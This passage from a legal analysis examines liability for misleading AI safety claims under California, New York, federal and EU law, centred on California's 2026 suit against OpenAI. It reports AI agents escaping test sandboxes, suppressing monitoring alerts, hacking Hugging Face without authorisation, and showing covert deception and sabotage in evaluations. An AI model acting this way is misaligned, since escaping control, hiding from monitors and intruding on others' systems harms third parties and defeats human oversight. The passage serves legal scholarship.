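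Courts therefore look mainly at how readers would understand the claim. In *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble* (2003), a California appeals court asked whether a significant portion of the intended audience, acting reasonably, could be misled. Most customers who read the invented developer's sentence about isolated environments and constant monitoring would think that the models stay inside and that someone would notice if one got out. The four recorded escapes contradict the first belief. Whether the second is accurate depends on what readers mean by monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests. A developer might honestly call that constant monitoring, but many readers would imagine a person watching.

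The UCL can also apply to what a company says about its operations rather than its products. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a California resident accused Nike of misleading the public about pay and conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike had made the statements in press releases and letters defending itself, and argued that the First Amendment protected them as part of a public debate. The California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that they were commercial speech because a business had made factual claims about its own operations to an audience of likely customers in order to promote sales. The First Amendment does not protect commercial speech that is false or misleading. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding whether the statements were commercial speech.

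By the same reasoning, a product page describing how a developer tests its models is probably commercial speech, while an executive's essay about the future of AI probably isn't, even if it includes a reassuring sentence about the company's safeguards. A blog post about a safety incident could be classified either way.

California's False Advertising Law is slightly more lenient to speakers than the UCL's fraudulent branch. It forbids a statement made to sell goods or services if the speaker knows, or would know with reasonable care, that the statement is untrue or misleading. This is a negligence standard, so a developer that took reasonable care has a defence that it would not have under the fraudulent branch.

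### Harsher remedies and guiltier states of mind

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC said it would look for a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The FTC can order a company to stop a deceptive practice without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone.

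The FTC usually needs to prove more to obtain money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency's power to seek injunctions does not allow it to obtain refunds for consumers. One remaining route is to obtain an order against the practice and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC can also seek civil penalties from a company that engages in a practice the agency has already ruled against in a contested case involving someone else, but only if the company actually knew that the practice was deceptive and unlawful. The agency sends companies copies of its earlier decisions partly to establish that knowledge. A developer making a new kind of claim about AI testing could argue that no earlier decision covers it.

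In general, the state of mind that the government or plaintiff must prove is guiltier for the harsher remedies:

| Law and remedy | State of mind required |
|---|---|
| FTC Act: order to stop | None |
| FTC Act: refunds after such an order | A reasonable person would have known that the practice was dishonest or fraudulent |
| FTC Act: penalties for copying a condemned practice | Actual knowledge |
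| UCL, fraudulent branch: injunction, restitution, penalties of up to $2,500 per violation | None, but willfulness affects the size of the penalty |
| False Advertising Law: similar civil remedies, and up to six months in jail | Knew or should have known |
| California fraud claim: punitive damages | Oppression, fraud or malice, by clear and convincing evidence |

This general pattern has exceptions. A company that breaks an FTC order can owe penalties even if it did not know it was doing so, although the order at least gave it notice of what to avoid. California is also stricter than the general pattern. It allows penalties under the UCL without proof of fault and makes careless advertising a crime. But when setting a UCL penalty, the judge must consider how willful the misconduct was, along with its seriousness and duration, the number of violations and the defendant's wealth. So although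 the Attorney General can establish a violation without proving the defendant's state of mind, it still affects the size of the penalty.

### California's allegations against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed *People v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, following the July attack on Hugging Face. The state's claims about OpenAI's conduct are all still allegations.

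The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight, and that it claimed to monitor its models robustly and test them in "sandboxes", isolated environments strong enough to contain them. These are the state's paraphrases, and the deception claim will depend on OpenAI's original wording and where it was published.

The state says that OpenAI in fact broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections that it builds into its public models. That allegation is weaker evidence of deception than it may sound, because a developer may need to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. Removing them is consistent with a promise of strict control if the environment around the model is secure.

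The allegations about monitoring contradict OpenAI's assurances more directly. The state says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days after it happened. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. That admission would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurances if they did promise constant oversight.

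The state also relies on the number of incidents. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The figure of 80 counts losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Publishing 27 cases could mislead readers who took the list to be complete. OpenAI might reply that it discovered the others later, or that they were too minor to publish.

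Bonta brings two claims. The first, under the UCL, covers both the allegedly misleading statements and the agents' unauthorised access to other people's systems. The second is for public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. The state cites the UCL and the nuisance statute on the cover of its complaint, but not the False Advertising Law. Under the UCL's fraudulent branch, the state will not have to prove that OpenAI should have known its assurances were misleading.

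California is seeking an injunction that would require OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state is also asking for restitution, disgorgement (giving up profits made through the alleged misconduct) and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

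The total penalty would depend mostly on how the judge counted violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two defendants could together owe at most $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2). If each of a million Californians who saw a misleading assurance counted as a violation, the maximum would be $5 billion. The UCL does not define a single violation, and courts have counted them in different ways. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about the marketing of surgical mesh, a California appeals court counted individual communications such as brochures. It approved $302 million in penalties under the UCL and the False Advertising Law for about 240,000 violations, at $1,250 each, half the maximum.

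OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the behaviour of its models since the attack. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. These steps could reduce a penalty or persuade a judge that an injunction is unnecessary, but they do not address whether the earlier assurances were misleading.

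No court has ruled on either claim. A few days after filing suit, Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*. The article reported no further step in the case.

### Signs that OpenAI "ignored or missed"

The phrase "ignored or missed" covers both recklessness and negligence. If OpenAI's staff ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, the company was probably reckless. If they missed signs that a reasonable developer would have noticed, OpenAI was negligent, or objectively reckless if the signs were obvious enough. Bonta's later phrase, "disregarded red flags", fits only recklessness.

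A plaintiff suing for securities fraud could not safely be this vague, because federal law requires the complaint to allege specific facts that support scienter. California can leave the question open under the UCL's fraudulent branch. It may have little choice, because the best evidence of what staff noticed would be internal messages and monitoring records, and the state says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

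The vague wording also makes it harder for OpenAI to defend itself. In a fraud case, its best defence would be that it did not see the signs. But if it had promised constant oversight, missing the signs for weeks would suggest that the promise was false, so evidence that OpenAI was unaware would help the state prove deception. OpenAI could avoid this problem by showing that it promised less than the state claims, or that good monitoring would also have missed the signs.

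Signs that appeared in July cannot show that OpenAI was careless when it published an assurance in March. To prove deception, however, the state needs to show only that the assurance was misleading while the public could read it. An accurate description of OpenAI's testing in March may have become misleading by July if the models had improved and the safeguards had not, and OpenAI could then be liable for leaving it on a website.

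### Why allege knowledge?

California alleges knowledge from the start, although the deception theory does not require it. It claims that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by "knowingly developing" advanced models without adequate safeguards, and that the company tested "models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment.

The first phrase is about how OpenAI developed its models and the second is about how dangerous they were, so neither directly accuses the company of knowing that its assurances were false. OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so the state should have little trouble proving that the company knew models could be dangerous. But a company can know that and still believe its test environment is strong enough. To prove that OpenAI lied, the state would have to show that the people behind the assurances knew the environment was weak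 or the monitoring incomplete.

Proof of knowledge could still help the state, most directly with the penalty, since the judge must consider willfulness. It could also help with the nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was hazardous. OpenAI could argue that the state must prove similar knowledge here. The state could answer that carelessness is enough because OpenAI ran the tests itself, whereas the paint companies had only promoted a product that other people used.

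The state may also need to prove knowledge for part of its UCL claim. A business practice is "unlawful" under the UCL if it breaks another law, and the plaintiff must then prove whatever that law requires. California's main computer crime statute, for example, punishes people who "knowingly" access systems without permission. It would be hard to apply "knowingly" to a company whose agents acted without instructions, though evidence that OpenAI knew its agents were escaping would make the state's argument easier.

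Evidence that OpenAI knew its statements were false, or was reckless about whether they were true, might also keep part of the state's case from failing if a court decided that some of those statements were not commercial speech. The First Amendment would then probably prevent the state from punishing them without proof of fault.

Other plaintiffs suing AI developers also allege guilty states of mind, but not always knowledge of a falsehood. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the UCL, seeking only an injunction. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they allege that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems." Much of their evidence is executives' public statements about how dangerous AI could be, which the nonprofits agree with.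 They therefore accuse the companies mainly of knowingly creating a danger, whereas California also accuses OpenAI of hiding one.

The eight states that sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 14 October make a more conventional charge. *Eight States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Risks* (Field, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of knowingly misleading the public about the chatbot's risks. They also called its conduct a "reckless" pursuit of profit, according to *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (Associated Press, 2026). Iowa's Attorney General, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI was "lying" (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Yet under Iowa's consumer fraud statute, she generally doesn't have to prove that a company knew a claim was false if she seeks only an injunction or refunds for consumers.

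In an earlier suit, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Florida's consumer statute allows those penalties only for willful violations, but it defines "willful" to include cases where the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive, so negligence can be enough.

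### Selective enforcement and candour

OpenAI complains that California has singled it out, which raises a broader objection to liability without fault. KPBS notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. If a misleading reassurance is unlawful however careful the developer was, several large developers may have broken the law, and an attorney general can choose which to sue. Most state attorneys general are elected, so they may prefer a famous defendant to a more blameworthy one.

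Some evidence weakens the most cynical version of this objection. Bonta is a Democrat, while seven of the eight states that sued over ChatGPT have Republican attorneys general. Bonta also said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But officials from both parties could still prefer to sue the company behind the best-known chatbot. Requiring fault would not end selective enforcement, though it would protect companies that had been careful.

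The objection about candour is stronger. California supports its case partly with incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. It also cites the company's October report that agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later paper's finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings gives their opponents evidence. A lawyer might advise them to publish only what a statute such as California's SB 53 requires.

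California answers that it is suing over OpenAI's assurances, not its admissions, and that OpenAI has been too secretive. This reply is fair but incomplete. The UCL punishes companies whose claims do not match the truth, and a company can bring the two closer by disclosing more or by promising less. The public loses little if developers stop publishing vague assurances of strict control, but it loses useful information if they also stop publishing reports of failed tests, which the UCL does not prevent the state from using as evidence.

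Supporters of liability without fault can also point out that courts adjust the remedy to the degree of fault. A judge can order a careful company to correct a misleading sentence and pay a small penalty, and can punish a dishonest company far more heavily. Courts usually refuse an injunction if the practice has stopped and is unlikely to resume. This flexibility is especially useful for new risks, because the state can have a false assurance corrected before anyone has settled what testing would have been reasonable.

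However, California courts have treated some penalty as mandatory once the state proves a violation, so a careful company cannot count on avoiding one. It also has to defend itself before the judge considers how careful it was, and the wide range of possible penalties may push it to settle. The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that defendants have no right to a jury in these cases, even when the state seeks penalties, so the protection for careful companies depends heavily on one judge's discretion.

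A developer at least cannot claim to have been surprised by these laws. In January 2025 the California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Legal Advisories on the Application of California Law*, told AI companies that the state's existing consumer protection laws applied to them. But the office did not explain in that warning how much monitoring a company needs before it can call its monitoring constant.

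### The four speakers under consumer law

If the invented developer puts its sentence about isolated environments on a product page, the Attorney General can sue under the UCL no matter which of the four speakers approved it, because the sentence is likely to mislead customers in every case. The speaker's state of mind affects which other laws apply and how much the developer pays.

The liar exposes the developer to the heaviest penalty, and the liar himself could face prosecution under the False Advertising Law. The avoider was at least negligent, so he has no defence under that law either. If he declined to read the document because he suspected what it contained, a judge could treat his conduct as nearly as willful as the liar's. If he was just too busy to read it, the penalty should be smaller.

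The motivated believer's sincerity does not protect the developer under the UCL. It would not help under the False Advertising Law either, because he did not take reasonable care. Sincerity could reduce the UCL penalty, but the size of the reduction is hard to predict. The judge must consider willfulness, and the statute has no rule for someone who persuaded himself of a convenient explanation. The FTC could obtain an order against the developer, but not a penalty that requires actual knowledge, unless someone else at the company had that knowledge.

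The careful speaker's outside check gives the developer a good defence under the False Advertising Law but none under the UCL. A judge who accepts that the speaker was careful can limit the remedy to a correction and a token penalty. That leniency would be harder to justify if the speaker learned of the four runs and left the sentence on the website, because he would then know it was misleading.

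## The false-statement rules in frontier AI laws

Under the UCL's fraudulent branch, a developer is liable for a misleading claim even if it took care and was simply mistaken. In that case, it has a defence under SB 53, a California statute that covers the most capable AI models and took effect on 1 January 2026, and under New York's similar Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect a year later. Legislators considered safety claims when they wrote both statutes, so they could choose a state of mind for this problem without working around an older law's wording.

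### Two bans and an exception

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* forbids every frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also forbids large developers to make such a statement about whether they follow their own "frontier AI framework", a document they must publish describing how they assess dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and respond to incidents.

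SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes many safety claims. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), summarised it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would usually fall outside SB 53, even if the chatbot harmed thousands of them in separate incidents. The invented developer's sentence about isolated environments is probably covered, because isolation is a way to stop a model from evading control.

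SB 53 does not limit its bans on false statements to advertising or official documents, so they could cover an interview or an executive's essay. Courts may require more than carelessness for liability when the speech is not commercial.

Neither ban mentions knowledge, recklessness or negligence. The state-of-mind requirement comes from an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances." Because a statement must meet both conditions, the exception does not cover an honest but unreasonable belief, which was a defence in *Derry*. This makes SB 53 close to a negligence rule.

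SB 53 is slightly stricter than negligence in one situation. Suppose sound tests support a claim, but the executive who makes it privately thinks the tests are wrong, and she turns out to be right. A negligence suit might fail because a reasonable speaker could have made the same claim. SB 53 would not excuse her, because she did not speak in good faith.

The exception could also turn out to be more lenient than negligence law. Negligence law covers care in obtaining information, whereas the exception depends on whether the statement was reasonable. A developer that never tested its network might argue that its claim of isolation was reasonable given the little it knew. A court could answer that the circumstances include the developer's ability to run the test, and that nobody should claim a network is isolated without checking. This answer seems right, since otherwise developers could protect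 themselves by not testing.

### Who has to prove good faith

The Legislature did not specify in section 22757.12 who must prove that a statement was reasonable and made in good faith. In California, whoever relies on an exception to a general statutory rule usually has to prove that the exception applies, as the state's Supreme Court held in *Simpson Strong-Tie v. Gore* (2010). Under that principle, the developer would have to prove both good faith and reasonableness.

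The developer will probably have to prove that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, although the question remains unsettled. The California Legislature provided that the two bans do "not apply" to such statements, which looks more like an ordinary exception. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave some support to the opposite view. It described the exception as clarifying that "materially false or misleading statement" does not include statements made reasonably and in good faith. If that is right, the Attorney General would have to prove unreasonableness or bad faith as part of the violation.

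Who bears the burden of proof could decide a close case, as it can under the English Misrepresentation Act, because the side that has to prove reasonableness loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

### A late concession

The bill did not contain the exception when the committee first approved it by ten votes to none. In its September 2025 analysis, the committee listed the exception among changes made since then to "address opposition concerns". Other changes included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September.

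Judging by the committee's description, the earlier ban would have made even careful developers liable. The Legislature then excused careful developers and cut the $10 million maximum penalty by 90%. It could sensibly have kept the higher maximum after the first change, because a large penalty is easier to justify when it falls only on people who were dishonest or careless. The only reason the committee gave for combining the two changes was the opposition to the bill.

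Dropping the audits may matter as much as either change. An outsider can rarely tell whether a developer has followed its own framework, so the state now depends on incident reports and on employees who come forward. SB 53 protects some of those employees from retaliation.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and allows only the Attorney General to seek it. For any company large enough to owe it, $1 million is less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue. The total could be higher if a court counted each publication of a claim as a separate violation. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but this section sets no penalty for them.

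### New York replaces knowledge with reasonableness

New York started with a different standard. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The New York Legislature's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, part of the December text, provided that a large developer must not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or regarding documents the section required. That wording would not have made the motivated believer liable.

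Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. It replaced the December provisions with new ones based on SB 53. The final version, the New York Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026), no longer includes the word "knowingly". Both bans and the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith are nearly identical to California's.

The amendment relaxed other parts of the Act. According to a comparison by the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment removed annual audits, special protection for whistleblowers and a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. But it made the rule on false statements stricter. A careless assurance in an interview can violate the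 final rule, although it would not have violated the December version, which required knowledge and covered only statements in or about certain documents.

A published copy of the December text gives its effective date as 19 March 2026, so the knowledge standard may have been law for eight days before Hochul signed the amendment. The replacement does not apply until 1 January 2027.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) allows the Attorney General to seek penalties from a large developer that breaks either ban, but rules out private suits based on the Act. Lawyers have read these penalties differently. Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, wrote that the Act provides no enforcement against frontier developers for misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this is true only of the smaller developers.

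New York also gave its Department of Financial Services power to make rules under the Act. The department might use that power to explain what developers should check before they describe their safeguards, which would make it easier to predict what counts as reasonable. As Cooley notes, California did not give a similar power to the agency that administers SB 53.

### The European rule

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may fine providers of general-purpose AI models if they "intentionally or negligently" break their duties under the Act. It may also fine them for intentionally or negligently giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

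The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted similar wording in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case. It held that a company can be fined if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it realised this. The regulator does not have to show that managers knew about the conduct. If courts read Article 101 the same way, a developer could not defend a false answer by showing that its evaluation team had kept the truth from its executives.

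But that part of Article 101 applies only when a regulator has asked a question. A misleading claim on a website does not break it, although the claim might break another duty in the Act or European consumer law.

| Law | False statements covered | State of mind | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk and its management; large developers' compliance with their frameworks | None stated, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt | California Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
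| RAISE Act, December 2025 text | Statements in or about required documents | Knowledge | New York Attorney General | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
| RAISE Act, final text | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | New York Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Information given to the Commission on request | Intention or negligence | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

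### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a disagreement about what OpenAI's own policy required.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates how dangerous a model's capabilities are. A model rated "High" for cybersecurity needs extra safeguards, including some to guard against it deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, OpenAI said it was treating the model as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI released the model without the safeguards against misbehaviour.

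OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked that ability. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

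The ambiguity helps OpenAI because two conflicting readings of an unclear sentence can both be reasonable. But OpenAI wrote the sentence, and courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A judge might be similarly reluctant to let a developer benefit from its own vague promise. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

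Records showing that OpenAI's staff had read the framework this way for months would be good evidence of a reasonable interpretation. If the reading first appeared as the launch approached, it would look more like the motivated believer's logging error. OpenAI did at least publish its reading in the system card, and anyone who read it there would know that the company thought the safeguards unnecessary and would be hard to mislead on that point. Someone who heard only that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" would not know this.

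OpenAI's belief about the model's autonomy also had to be reasonable. The company relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Its system card reports that the model succeeded in 80% of simulated network attack scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But this improvement does not show that the model had reached the level at which the safeguards applied. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

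OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it applied the cyber safeguards as a precaution. It could not measure the model's autonomy definitively either, but it proceeded as if the model lacked it. There may be a good explanation for the difference, since the model had passed every threshold in OpenAI's three cyber tests, while OpenAI said its autonomy tests suggested the model lacked that capability. Still, a company claiming that its belief was reasonable should be able to explain why it took precautions in one case and not the other.

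Apollo Research tested the model for deception and sabotage. It found low but not zero rates of covert deception and greater skill at sabotage, and noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, as OpenAI's argument about autonomy was. However, Apollo had instructed the model to commit sabotage in short, artificial tasks, so its results do not show that the model could work independently for long periods.

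On this evidence, OpenAI would have a respectable argument that its claim of compliance was reasonable. It would have more trouble if the Attorney General alleged that it had broken its framework, because SB 53 separately penalises large developers for failing to comply with their frameworks, and the good-faith exception covers only statements. A court would then have to decide what the framework required. If OpenAI's reading was reasonable but wrong, the company could owe a penalty for failing to comply, though not for saying that it had complied.

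The argument resurfaced after the attack on Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, as saying that the model behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so it does not prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex in February. But it would make the same defence much harder to use for the newer models.

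Johnston also acknowledged that the framework was vague about when a model reaches "Critical", its highest risk level. One test is whether the model can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face qualified. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework but lets the developer decide how precise to make it. A vaguer framework makes it harder to prove that a claim of compliance was false.

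### Enforcement so far

The California Attorney General's Office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. The press had reported no suit or penalty under the false-statement clause by mid-November 2026.

California's suit against OpenAI does not appear to rely on the clause either. Neither the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) nor The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* mentions SB 53 when describing the state's claims. The state could still use the clause indirectly, through the UCL's ban on "unlawful" practices.

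Bonta may have had practical reasons to prefer the UCL. Under its fraudulent branch, he can seek an injunction without showing that a statement concerned a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI cannot defend itself by proving that the statement was reasonable. He can also challenge statements OpenAI made before SB 53 took effect. However, the maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation from each defendant, rather than the $1 million available under SB 53.

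OpenAI might argue that the Legislature meant SB 53's exception to protect careful developers from the UCL too, but this argument would probably fail. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use the UCL against conduct that another statute clearly permits. But the court also held that a statute does not permit conduct merely by not forbidding it, and SB 53's exception only limits SB 53's own bans. A developer excused under SB 53 could therefore still face an injunction and a penalty under the UCL.

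### Does the clause teach developers to say less?

In an online discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one objection was that the clause gives AI companies a reason not to talk about catastrophic risk. Any statement might turn out to be misleading, so a company may be safer if its staff avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts, especially if their views are unpopular.

Supporters of SB 53 can answer that the law requires developers to disclose some things. Large developers must publish a framework and, with each new model they release, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but they must generally explain what kind of material they removed and why, and they must keep the full version for five years. The Attorney General could compare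 the two versions in a dispute.

This reply is strongest for released models. Developers must publish a report when they make a model available to others, but not when they use it only internally. Large developers send summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public does not see them. The bill once required public disclosure of these assessments, but legislators removed that requirement along with the audits. This gap is serious because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

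Developers can also meet the publication duties with fairly bland documents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. New York requires large developers to describe their methods "in detail", which may help a little. The clause could most discourage speech that neither state requires, such as an engineer's interview about a danger she has just begun to suspect. The exception should reassure an engineer who makes her uncertainty clear, but only if her company's lawyers trust courts to apply it sensibly.

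### The four speakers under SB 53

Suppose the invented developer is large enough to owe a penalty, and a court finds that its sentence about isolated environments is materially misleading and concerns catastrophic risk. The liar did not speak in good faith, so the exception cannot apply and the developer is liable. The avoider may have spoken in good faith if he was just busy, but it was not reasonable to describe the tests without reading an available report on them, so the developer is liable in that case too.

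If the court accepts that the motivated believer was sincere, he acted in good faith, but his belief was unreasonable because he did nothing to check his theory about the logging error. Under New York's December text, he would have escaped a penalty of up to $10 million. Under the final text, his company could owe up to $1 million for a first violation. His sincerity might not reduce the amount, because both states tie the penalty to the severity of the violation and, unlike the UCL, neither state's law lists willfulness as a factor for the judge to consider.

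The careful speaker believed the sentence was true and had commissioned a proper check, so he has a good claim to the exception. His company's position is less certain if its evaluation team already had the report on the four runs. A court could find that he acted reasonably but the company did not, because a reasonable developer would make sure such a report reached whoever approved its safety claims.

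If the developer learns of the four runs a month later and leaves the sentence online, it could point out that the exception concerns how a statement "was made". Read literally, the exception would protect an assurance that was reasonable when published, even after the developer knew it was misleading. The state would have to argue that the developer makes the statement again each day the sentence stays on its website.

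## How incentives shape sincere belief about safety

SB 53 excuses a statement only if it was reasonable as well as made in good faith. The reasonableness requirement matters only if some speakers sincerely hold unreasonable beliefs about their own systems. Psychologists and economists have found considerable evidence that having a stake in a question can change what people sincerely believe about it, although much of that evidence comes from students playing for small sums.

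### How a stake becomes a belief

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that seems reasonable. The motivated believer at the invented developer has such a justification, because network logs do sometimes contain errors. His stake in the launch can affect in several ways how he comes to accept it.

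He searches less, because once he thinks of a logging error he has an answer he likes, and he never asks for the network records that could prove him wrong.

He also scrutinises welcome evidence less than unwelcome evidence. Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed this in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992) with a sham medical test, in which participants put saliva on a paper strip that never changed colour. Some believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had an enzyme deficiency. Those who took it as bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to retest themselves. Similarly, a developer may put 396 clean runs straight into the report without anyone asking whether the monitoring was switched on.

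An engineer with an incentive to believe a system is safe reads ambiguous evidence favourably. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) cite a survey in which 94% of college professors said they did above-average work. They argue that people can rate themselves this highly because they are free to choose what counts as good work. People show no noticeable bias about their punctuality, where the standard is clear. An engineer can similarly choose what counts as an "isolated environment", but has much less freedom to interpret "no model connected to an outside server".

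Finally, he forgets bad news. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020), Florian Zimmermann gave participants an intelligence test and then imperfect information about how they ranked against others. At first, both good and bad news changed their beliefs. A month later, the good news still affected their beliefs, but the effect of the bad news had faded, and participants were worse at recalling the bad news. A manager who read about the four runs in March might therefore write a confident sentence in May without feeling that he was hiding anything.

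He need not lie at any of these points, so a test of honesty would not catch him. A court would learn more by comparing how hard he looked for faults in the bad results with how hard he looked in the good ones.

### Predicting a judge's award

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995) tested whether taking a side changes what people honestly expect. Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the design. Two participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each predicted how much the judge had awarded, and the researchers paid a $1 bonus for a prediction within $5,000 of the real figure, $30,560. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and both paid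 legal costs for every five minutes they took. If they failed to agree, the judge's award applied.

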